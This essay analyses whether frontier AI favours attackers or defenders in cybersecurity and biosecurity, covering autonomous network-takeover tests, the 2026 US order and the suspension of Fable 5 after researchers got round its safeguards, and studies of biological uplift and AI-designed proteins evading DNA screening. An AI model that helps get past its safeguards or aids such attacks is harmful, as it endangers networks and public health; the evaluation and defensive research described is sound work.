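*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage on the test, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks.

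Twelve successes in a row are fairly strong evidence, because a model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of achieving them. In April, by contrast, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on the easier network. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it got stuck in the ordinary office systems. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

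Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three ways the December test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

The lack of a security team may matter most. The outside evaluator Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting flaws but hardly better at avoiding detection, where it scored 52 per cent against its predecessor's 51. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model posed a meaningful risk to real systems but never broke into a fully hardened target. AISI's result was different, presumably because the two evaluators hardened their targets differently.

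The NCSC's two warnings concern different attackers. In November it described criminals who used cheap models to break into organisations that had left old weaknesses unfixed. In December it described a test of the world's best models, without their safeguards, against a network whose builders had followed most of the official advice. Ordinary security can be enough against those criminals but not against the models in the test, so it will stop being enough once criminals get similar models.

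In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in the second half of November, so the same lag would produce a downloadable equivalent between March and June 2027. It would probably also be cheaper to run. On the tasks AISI compared earlier in the year, an open-weight model cost about one forty-fifth as much as a closed one. At that ratio, a $168 attack would cost less than $4, though the saving may be smaller for long attacks than for short tasks.

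### Small hospitals, councils and utilities

Large technology companies can respond to a warning like the one in December, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about firms that can't, which it calls trailing-edge organisations. They depend on old software, have few or no security staff, and are slow to install patches. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year. The paper discusses companies, but many small hospitals, local councils and water utilities also fit the description.

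Small organisations had reason to neglect security, since they could expect that nobody would bother to attack them. Few people had the skills to do so, many of those who did could earn a good living in legal software jobs, and the police caught some of the others. There were far more vulnerable targets than people able to attack them.

AI changes this calculation even if the target stays exactly the same. Suppose that breaking into a small council takes $5,000 worth of skilled labour, and that one attack in 50 brings in $20,000. The average attack earns $400, so the criminal loses $4,600 on each and soon stops. If a model does the same work for $168, the average attack makes a profit of $232. If it costs $4, the criminal breaks even when one victim in 5,000 pays. (These figures leave out the cost of negotiating with victims and laundering the money, which AI may not reduce as much.)

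According to the paper, organisations tend to increase their security spending sharply after a successful attack, so many of them will probably learn about the change by being attacked. They also have less reason to spend money preventing breaches because they suffer only part of the harm. A firm that loses its customers' data, for example, is rarely liable for the harm to those customers.

The paper argues that catching up with today's best-defended companies may not be enough, because AI also shortens the time attackers need to turn a newly published flaw into an attack. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC told IT teams to put fewer of their systems on the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Two-thirds of British businesses had no policy of patching even within a fortnight. A council with one overworked technician can't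 patch by hand that quickly, and a hospital can't always restart the computer that runs a scanner to install a patch.

Public help with such ordinary security work has shrunk in the United States. CISA lost more than a third of its staff in 2025, and Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reported that funding cuts had also changed how state and local governments and the utilities they run pay for security. If officials cite attacks on water utilities as a reason to build stronger AI, it is fair to ask why the help those utilities already had was considered expendable.

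### Which remedies need a frontier model

| Remedy | Who does most of the work | Does it need a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security | The organisation | No |
| Secure-by-default software | The supplier | No, though AI can help to rewrite old code |
| Managed AI defence | An outside security company | Not against known tools, but possibly against new kinds of attack |
| Limits on attackers' access | AI developers | No, although the limits have to cover frontier models |

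Basic security means installing patches, requiring a second proof of identity at login, removing old accounts and taking unneeded systems off the internet. Some evidence suggests that it works. In a 2024 speech, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, cited research by insurers on Cyber Essentials, the government's list of basic controls. Organisations with these controls were 92 per cent less likely to claim on their cyber insurance (NCSC, 2024). Those organisations are probably more careful in other ways too, so the controls may explain only part of the difference. The figure also predates the new attack tools.

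Frontier models often exploit ordinary security weaknesses. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Closing those routes would at least force an attacker's model to find a harder way in.

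Secure-by-default software suits trailing-edge organisations better because it requires little work from them. A supplier can ship a product that updates itself, has no default password and requires two-factor authentication from the first day. That single decision by the supplier protects every customer, including a council with one technician. The secure-by-default approach does much less for equipment that people bought 15 years ago and can't afford to replace.

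In managed defence, a security company watches many clients' networks and acts for them at any hour, so a small hospital can share the cost of specialists it could not hire on its own. Much of this needs no advanced AI, at least while attackers use tools that are easy to detect. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI has published 102 internet addresses and a set of technical fingerprints linked to ARTEX. Ordinary software can check a network for these. The NCSC warns that future tools may be harder to detect.

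AI developers can also make it harder for criminals to use their models. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but criminals can try again. If each attempt were independent, at least one of ten would succeed with a probability of 59 per cent against the newer model, and almost certainly against the older one. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, so a persistent criminal may lose the account before succeeding. These measures do not apply to open-weight models, and illegal resellers make it harder to know who the user is.

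### The case for defence at machine speed

Supporters of stronger AI can accept everything above about basic security and still argue that it won't be enough. An attacker's agent can take over a company overnight, while the people who might have stopped it are asleep. Even human criminals took only 48 minutes on average in 2024 to move from the first machine they entered to another, according to the security company CrowdStrike. When thousands of agents attack at once, no human team can keep up, so a machine has to respond.

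Zero Energy strengthens the argument, because its builders had followed most of the advice and the models still found a way through. Another model of similar ability might have found that way first. A company could run GPT-6.2 Astra against its own network and close any routes it found, for close to AISI's $168. Before these results, the NCSC had already treated keeping pace with frontier AI as critical to resilience in a 2025 assessment. It also correctly forecast that unpatched systems would face more attacks.

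This is probably the best argument for capable defensive AI, but it combines speed with intelligence. A simple rule can disconnect a suspicious machine in a second. The difficulty is deciding when to do it, since a false alarm also does damage. A defender should disconnect a machine if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that the alarm is real, L is the loss that disconnecting the machine would prevent, and C is the cost of disconnecting an innocent one. Suppose L is $500,000. For an office laptop, C might be $500, and the defender should act whenever p is above 0.1 per cent. For a server that a hospital ward depends on, C might be $50,000, and p has to be above 9 per cent. An alarm system that is right once in every 50 alarms, or 2 per cent of the time, is therefore good enough to control the laptop but not the server. A more capable model could help with the server by telling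 real attacks from false alarms more reliably.

The FBI's advice draws a similar line. It wants automatic containment of AI attacks, but with a person approving payments.

The measured evidence that AI helps defenders is too thin to support the argument for faster development. IBM's 2025 study of data breaches found that organisations making extensive use of AI and automation in security dealt with a breach 80 days sooner, and spent $1.9 million less on it, than those using none. But IBM sells such tools, and organisations that can afford them are usually better run in other ways, which may explain some of the difference. The tools also predate the models of 2026, so any real benefit did not depend on those models. The AI contest described earlier is less encouraging, because defending agents often broke the service they were protecting.

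Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now, because autonomous defence was not mature enough to rely on. He drew on the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that problems of attack are technical and problems of defence are political. An attacker can release an agent and see what happens, while a defender must first persuade the people who run the payroll or the operating theatre to let software switch things off. A stronger model would not persuade them, though a record of fewer mistakes might. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) adds that defenders can do much to prepare in the meantime.

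Zero Energy can't show whether an equally capable defender would have stopped the models, because it didn't include one. AISI said in April that it planned tests with active monitoring and real-time response to incidents. Those tests would provide much better evidence than another takeover with no defender.

Even if such tests favour the defender, "equally capable" means as good as criminals' models, which are some months behind the frontier, and defenders can already buy better ones. Defenders would need the next frontier model if criminals stole the current one or got it through resellers, or if defence turned out to need a stronger model than attack does. Otherwise, what they lack is people to install and supervise the existing models and act on their findings. A hospital with nobody to make repairs would get little more for its $168 than a list of its vulnerabilities.

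## How the US government used the argument in 2026

In early June 2026 the US government cited security threats as a reason to get the most capable AI models to defenders quickly. Ten days later it cited them as a reason to restrict two of those models, and it lifted the restrictions before the end of the month.

Until spring 2026, the Trump administration mostly wanted AI companies to move fast, without new rules, to beat China. In May it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios described this as a sharp change (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The White House then invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order, but abruptly postponed it (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). President Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June.

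### The order of 2 June

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), commits the government to seeing the best technology "deployed rapidly to confront any and all threats". Its main parts are:

- The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.
- Developers can choose to give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
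- Developers and the government together pick those partners, who use their early access to protect critical infrastructure.
- The Treasury, with the NSA and CISA, sets up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, checks the findings and helps to distribute patches.
- The Attorney General gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.
- Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or approval for developing or releasing one.

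Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations most need help, but CISA had fewer staff to provide it after the previous year's cuts.

The government rejected licensing partly for legal reasons. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software company Black Duck calls voluntary review "the legal ceiling" on what a president can do without Congress.

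Officials finished the detailed rules by their August deadline but would not say what was in them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that only selected companies would know the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia accepted the arrangement at a White House meeting. Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, since a published test could help attackers or let developers train for it, but the reason for keeping the procedure secret too is less clear.

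The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened in July. It fits the evidence from Project Glasswing, where flaws were found much faster than they were fixed, better than any other part of the order. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a body which checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would be valuable. But she said the group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles the reports had too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract thieves, the same risk the NSA took with its stored exploits. Alex Stamos said that no new body was needed because Congress had already given CISA the job, and that the government should restaff CISA.

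### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter about the models. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever they were. That covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

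Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), so the stated threat was from states. A report by Amazon researchers prompted the decision, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

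In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Kimi K2.7 comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company, so if these tests are right, the bypass gave Chinese intelligence nothing it couldn't get domestically. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal to lose. But R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and also thought Amazon's team had only asked what "normal defenders would ask AI".

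Anthropic objected more broadly that no developer can make a model immune to such tricks, and that the same standard would therefore halt new releases across the industry. It still said the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in law.

Lutnick's position has some merit. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, which Anthropic said was the best in the world at finding and exploiting flaws. Only the safeguards kept that ability from Fable's users. On the first day, officials could not be sure how far the bypass went, and a short pause while they found out would have been a defensible precaution. But that would not explain why they also restricted Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to approved Glasswing partners. It also would not explain an 18-day suspension, unless the government's own tests contradicted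 Anthropic's.

Nationality was also an odd dividing line. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, whereas his letter covered almost everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident. The letter therefore applied to a French hospital but not to an American criminal. The essay also questions whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user never receives the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

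### What defenders lost

More than 80 security specialists signed a protest letter within two days, and nearly 150 had signed by the time Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", as quoted in The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Stamos, who organised the letter, works for a company that sells AI security tools.

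The direct loss was probably modest. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and open-source maintainers already had a long queue of reported flaws to work through during any pause in finding more. Companies with staff to repair their own software lost more, because they could have acted on new findings immediately.

Foreign defenders waited longest for access to Mythos 5. On 26 June the Commerce Department let organisations on an approved list use the model again, after judging the safeguards against "diversion risks" adequate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Those organisations were American, and when Commerce lifted all the controls four days later, Anthropic was still arranging access for its other partners, including the international ones.

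The suspension also had a lasting downside for ordinary users. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also stops harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, advance copies of its threat reports, and staff and computing power for joint research. In Bove (2026), Lutnick describes the two weeks of talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. He also said that no other department had needed to review the letter, according to S&P Global (2026). The framework is still legally voluntary, but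 companies have seen what may happen if they decline.

### Allies who depend on American models

The governments most directly affected were US allies. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the US government proved in June that it can withdraw this access within days and without notice, even from allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

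Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance, because promises of access were never fully credible. Few countries can do the same with AI, because the cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times each year, and the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend cheaper protection, such as negotiated guarantees of access, open-weight models on a country's own machines, regional cooperation and better basic security.

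They accept that the danger lies mostly in the future, since basic security failings still cause most successful break-ins. Europe's banking supervisors had taken a similar position in May, when many banks had no access to Mythos Preview. In the World Economic Forum's *Banks race to patch cyber vulnerabilities and other cybersecurity news* (2026), Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank says that lack of access is "no excuse for doing nothing".

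Open-weight models are imperfect insurance for allies. The strongest are Chinese, and Beijing could restrict future ones. If allies instead pay for open-weight models of their own, criminals will be able to download those too. A directive meant to keep dangerous capabilities from hostile actors could therefore give more countries a reason to spread them.

### The call for "overmatch"

Other officials continued to argue for speed. When Gold Eagle opened, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to use frontier AI to "stay ahead of our adversaries" (White House, 2026). Pentagon head Pete Hegseth spoke of a "wartime footing", and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross of "cementing American AI dominance". The fact sheet for the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), linked the order to a March strategy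 that called for using American cyber capabilities in both offensive and defensive missions.

None of these officials named the adversaries. The order deals with criminals in its section on prosecution, but its aims refer only to "adversaries" and "external threats". Neither the order nor the Gold Eagle announcement mentions terrorists. "Adversary" could mean a ransomware gang or the Chinese army, and dominance over one is of little use against the other.

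Booz Allen, a contractor to US defence and security agencies, made the fullest case for building more. Its report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) demands "cyber overmatch", a military term for an advantage so large that an opponent can't offset it. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it published the report alongside Guile, a new product for defending against AI attackers (Booz Allen, 2026). In *America's Cyber Strategy Into Action*, it also asks the government to change its purchasing rules and make more use of industry.

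Booz Allen set 18 American and Chinese models to attack a company-style network on their own, and scored them from the network's logs rather than from the models' own reports. Each model's overall score was the average of two scores out of 100, one for finding flaws in compiled software and one for progress through a break-in. Claude Mythos scored 80, the next American model 49 and the best Chinese model 38. Only Mythos could reliably take over the network, but Booz Allen expected most models to be able to do so within six months. The company concluded that, because the United States can't regulate foreign or downloadable models, it has to lead in AI for both attack and defence.

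The evidence supports the urgency more strongly than the remedy. Claude Sonnet rivalled Mythos once Booz Allen gave it a good attack harness. If fairly simple software can improve an ordinary model that much, an American lead in models gives less protection than the scores suggest, and defenders can also get more out of the models they have. The lead is also shrinking. The best Chinese score for carrying out a break-in was 39 points below the American record in the first edition, but only 16 points below by 28 October (Booz Allen, 2026). GLM-5.3-Flash, the Chinese model that narrowed the gap, runs on a user's own computer, where no provider can monitor it.

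*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that by most estimates China will match the new American models in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already. It gives this short lead as a reason to hurry with defensive measures.

Booz Allen names both states and criminals as threats. It expects AI to put advanced attacks within reach of "criminal and non-state actors", which is a fair reading of the autumn's events. But its offensive programme is meant to "impose costs on adversaries", and that works best against a government, which can be located and has something to lose. Police can take down a gang's servers, but they did not need a frontier model to do this with illegal copies of Cobalt Strike. Offensive operations also depend on unfixed flaws, while Gold Eagle exists to get flaws fixed, so a government that wants both has to decide which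 flaws to report.

Much of the report's practical advice is better than its slogan. Booz Allen recommends binding deadlines for critical infrastructure to prove it can contain an attack, repeated testing of the world's models, and controlled access for defenders. It also says that feeding AI attackers false information cut their success by more than 95 per cent in its tests. Booz Allen sells this technique, but if the figure is even roughly right, it supports using deception rather than a bigger model. The company expects the advantage to start moving back to defenders within one to two years, partly because they know their own networks.

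### What the three policies assume

| Question | Order of 2 June | Directive of 12 June | Overmatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Criminals and unnamed adversaries | Foreign military intelligence | States and criminals |
| Need | Defenders should have frontier models as well as ordinary tools | Defenders can do without the two newest models for a while | The US needs better AI than its opponents for attack and defence |
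| Balance | Early access favours defenders | A bypass favours attackers | Attackers lead now, but defenders can regain the advantage |
| Head start | A few weeks' early access is useful | Keeping foreigners out preserves it | The US can sustain it |
| Side effects | Voluntary testing can manage them | The model may be too dangerous to share | More offensive AI is worth the risk of theft or copying |

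The order and the directive are more consistent than their timing suggests, because both try to give a capability to defenders and keep it from attackers. The order does this by choosing partners, which is at least somewhat related to how people will use a model, while the directive did it by nationality. The call for overmatch depends on the most assumptions, because it requires a lead to last long enough for defenders to use it.

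Congress could replace private letters with a public procedure. Transformer reported on 4 December that members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three is law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, which Trump declined to authorise in his order.

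Such a power would have given officials a clearer basis for acting on the Amazon report, and Anthropic a clearer way to respond. But it would not affect a Chinese model that criminals have already downloaded. How much it would slow criminals down depends on how much open-weight developers learn from leading American companies.

The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Unlike the June order and Booz Allen, it treats speed itself as a possible danger. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, more than twice the length of Glasswing's head start.

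## AI and biological weapons

Biology is the hardest case for the defence argument, because most people who study the subject think attackers have the advantage. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but defenders against a pathogen have to design a vaccine or drug, test it on volunteers, manufacture it and deliver it to people who may not want it. While they do this, a contagious pathogen keeps spreading without any more work by the attacker.

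If an outbreak causes 100 infections in its first week and the weekly number doubles every week, there will be about 100,000 new infections a week ten weeks later, and about 100 million ten weeks after that. A response that starts two weeks sooner starts when there are a quarter as many new infections a week.

Attackers have this advantage only after releasing an agent that spreads from person to person, which anthrax rarely does. They must first obtain and produce the agent, and Aum Shinrikyo failed to do that despite its money. So a lot depends on whether AI enables more people to release one.

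Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that attackers have the advantage. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that AI might help shift the balance towards defence, but that until it does, the main protection is to prevent misuse. He was more cautious about biology than his company was about software that April, when it presented Project Glasswing as a step towards a lasting advantage for defenders.

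In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* chapter on biological and chemical risks, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI adds to the danger. They think that better detection, vaccines and drugs developed with AI are probably an important part of the defence. They do not themselves judge whether offence or defence is ahead, and the finding that offence is already ahead comes from a single study they cite.

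### Answering questions and writing plans

AI models have been good at answering biology questions for some time. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Researchers have run controlled studies of uplift, or how much access to a model improves people's performance, because a high test score does not show that a novice with the same model could do anything dangerous.

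One of the first tests of whether AI helps people plan biological attacks was a RAND exercise published in 2024, which used models from the summer of 2023. RAND had 15 teams plan an attack, randomly assigning each to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. Experts who graded the plans found no significant difference in viability, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). With 15 teams, the exercise could have detected only a very large effect, and the models are long out of date.

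Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a much larger study on an unreleased model. They asked 527 people with little or no scientific training to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each type of weapon, one group had only a search engine, another had the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help a day later. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

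The study counted the model as providing uplift only if it raised a score by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. The model met this standard for radiological weapons, and Amazon changed the model before release. It did not meet the standard for biology, although experts rated the instruction in 19 per cent of the AI-assisted biology plans as expert-level. A model that helped only with new plans would also have failed, so the result does not rule out some uplift.

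Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on narrower work, eight sets of biology problems done on computers. Some novices had AI and others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had ample time.

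The AI models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so the novices were limiting the models' performance. If that is still true, uplift could grow as people get used to AI, or as AI agents need less direction, even if the models gain no new biological knowledge.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Zhang and colleagues set problems with correct answers, while an attack plan depends on a long series of correct steps, including several that have little to do with biology. Anthropic's trials in 2025 did find notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. But Zhang and colleagues note that such trials had only eight to ten participants.

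### Work in a real laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from a trial by Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks like those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. Their only training was in safety and how to use AI.

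| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Too few people completed the core tasks to show much about AI's effect on them. The first result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

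Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, as one would expect if the difficulty lay in handling cells and equipment. A later analysis of the participants' conversations with AI makes it much less certain that the need for hands-on skill protects against novices, which many people took the trial to prove.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked at one task in which participants had to choose materials from a list and then assemble them. The original trial counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Of these, 12 finished the task, so about four in five seemed to have failed at the assembly stage. But many of the 56 had asked for wrong materials as well as the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent)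 succeeded.

Much of the failure therefore happened at a step people could have done on a computer, where the AI often gave bad advice. The researchers, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The 41 per cent may be too high an estimate for everyone, since people who chose the right materials may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the 2025 result is not a good estimate of what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

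*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio staff, goes further, arguing that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest way to misuse biology needs only basic laboratory skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) had already argued that AI could guide a motivated user to a weapon. Aum's failure is some evidence on the other side, though Aum had no AI to consult. The Active Site trial was also easier than a real attack would be, because it supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants practised the steps separately instead of carrying one product through from beginning to end.

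Even a large uplift in the laboratory would not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would expect human-caused outbreaks to be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. That is only an opinion, and forecasters had greatly overestimated how many people would complete the Active Site tasks. But a smaller increase makes sense, since most people who could use the help do not want to start an epidemic.

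### What AI adds for skilled people

The larger trials all used novices, but the FBI believes a trained scientist sent the anthrax letters. The main evidence on skilled users is in system cards, the reports AI companies publish on a model's abilities and risks.

Anthropic has two thresholds for how much a model can help people make weapons. A model meets the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to produce and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It meets the second if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as meeting the first threshold, as a precaution, but judged that it did not meet the second.

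Biologists who tested the model gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saved an expert time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. They found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and doses that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model often caught such errors, while others carried them forward. If that pattern is general, people who already know a good deal gain the most from AI.

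Anthropic said its decision on the second threshold was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers with ample resources. MCNAIR, which published an outside review, objects that Anthropic's judgement on this threshold may depend on fewer than ten experts. OpenAI treats its GPT-5.6 models as "High" risk in biology and chemistry, and Notebookcheck reports that GPT-6 Astra has the same rating, which is one level below the top.

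*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases from Anthropic's September threat report in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. Such research often has a legitimate purpose too, so the cases do not prove that anyone meant harm.

### How Microsoft researchers found and closed a gap in DNA screening

Someone who wants to make a virus or toxin will often need to order DNA from a company. Many of these companies run software that compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences. In October 2023 a team led by Microsoft's Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz began to study whether AI could defeat this check. A protein-design model can rewrite a protein so that its sequence no longer looks much like the original but its shape and function probably stay the same.

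The team used openly available design software to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, but did not make any of them. They then tested four screening programs on the corresponding DNA sequences. Two programs did fairly well, one had mixed results and one missed most of the variants.

The researchers treated the problem like a zero-day vulnerability in software, informing the makers of the programs and public authorities in confidence. Three of the four makers updated their programs, and the repair took about ten months. Afterwards the programs caught an average of about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. The team published the results in *Science* in October 2025 and let an independent body decide who may see the sensitive data.

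This is the clearest case of AI research finding and closing a gap in biological defence, but several gaps remained. About 3 per cent of the variants most likely to work still passed screening. Nobody knew how many of the variants would have worked, so the team could not say how dangerous the gap was before or after the update. The update also improved screening only at companies that installed it, and in 2025 US law did not require suppliers to screen orders.

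The study supports using AI to test defences but gives little support for building stronger general models. The team used specialised tools that were already free, and the repair was an update to ordinary screening software. AI had also created the weakness, so the ten months of work mostly restored protection that DNA companies had before protein-design tools existed.

The screening programs will need more updates as AI improves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert on several tasks, including a test of evading DNA screening. In a similar test by Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it increasingly doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work in a living cell.

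### The claim that biodefence needs frontier AI

AI companies say that the models that could help an attacker can also help detect outbreaks and design vaccines and drugs. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. OpenAI said in June 2025 that the same abilities that raise the risk also advance medicine. Later that year it led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a start-up that wants spending on biological defences to grow along with the abilities of AI.

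At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, Sam Altman said one of his main fears was that somebody hostile would get superintelligence first and use it, perhaps to design a biological weapon, before everyone else had a version strong enough to defend them. But having an equally strong model would not by itself protect anyone from a virus that was already spreading. The model would have to help people respond in time.

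In one of Anthropic's exercises, five teams each spent 16 hours using Mythos 5.1 to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Such help would be useful in an emergency to a country with too few specialists.

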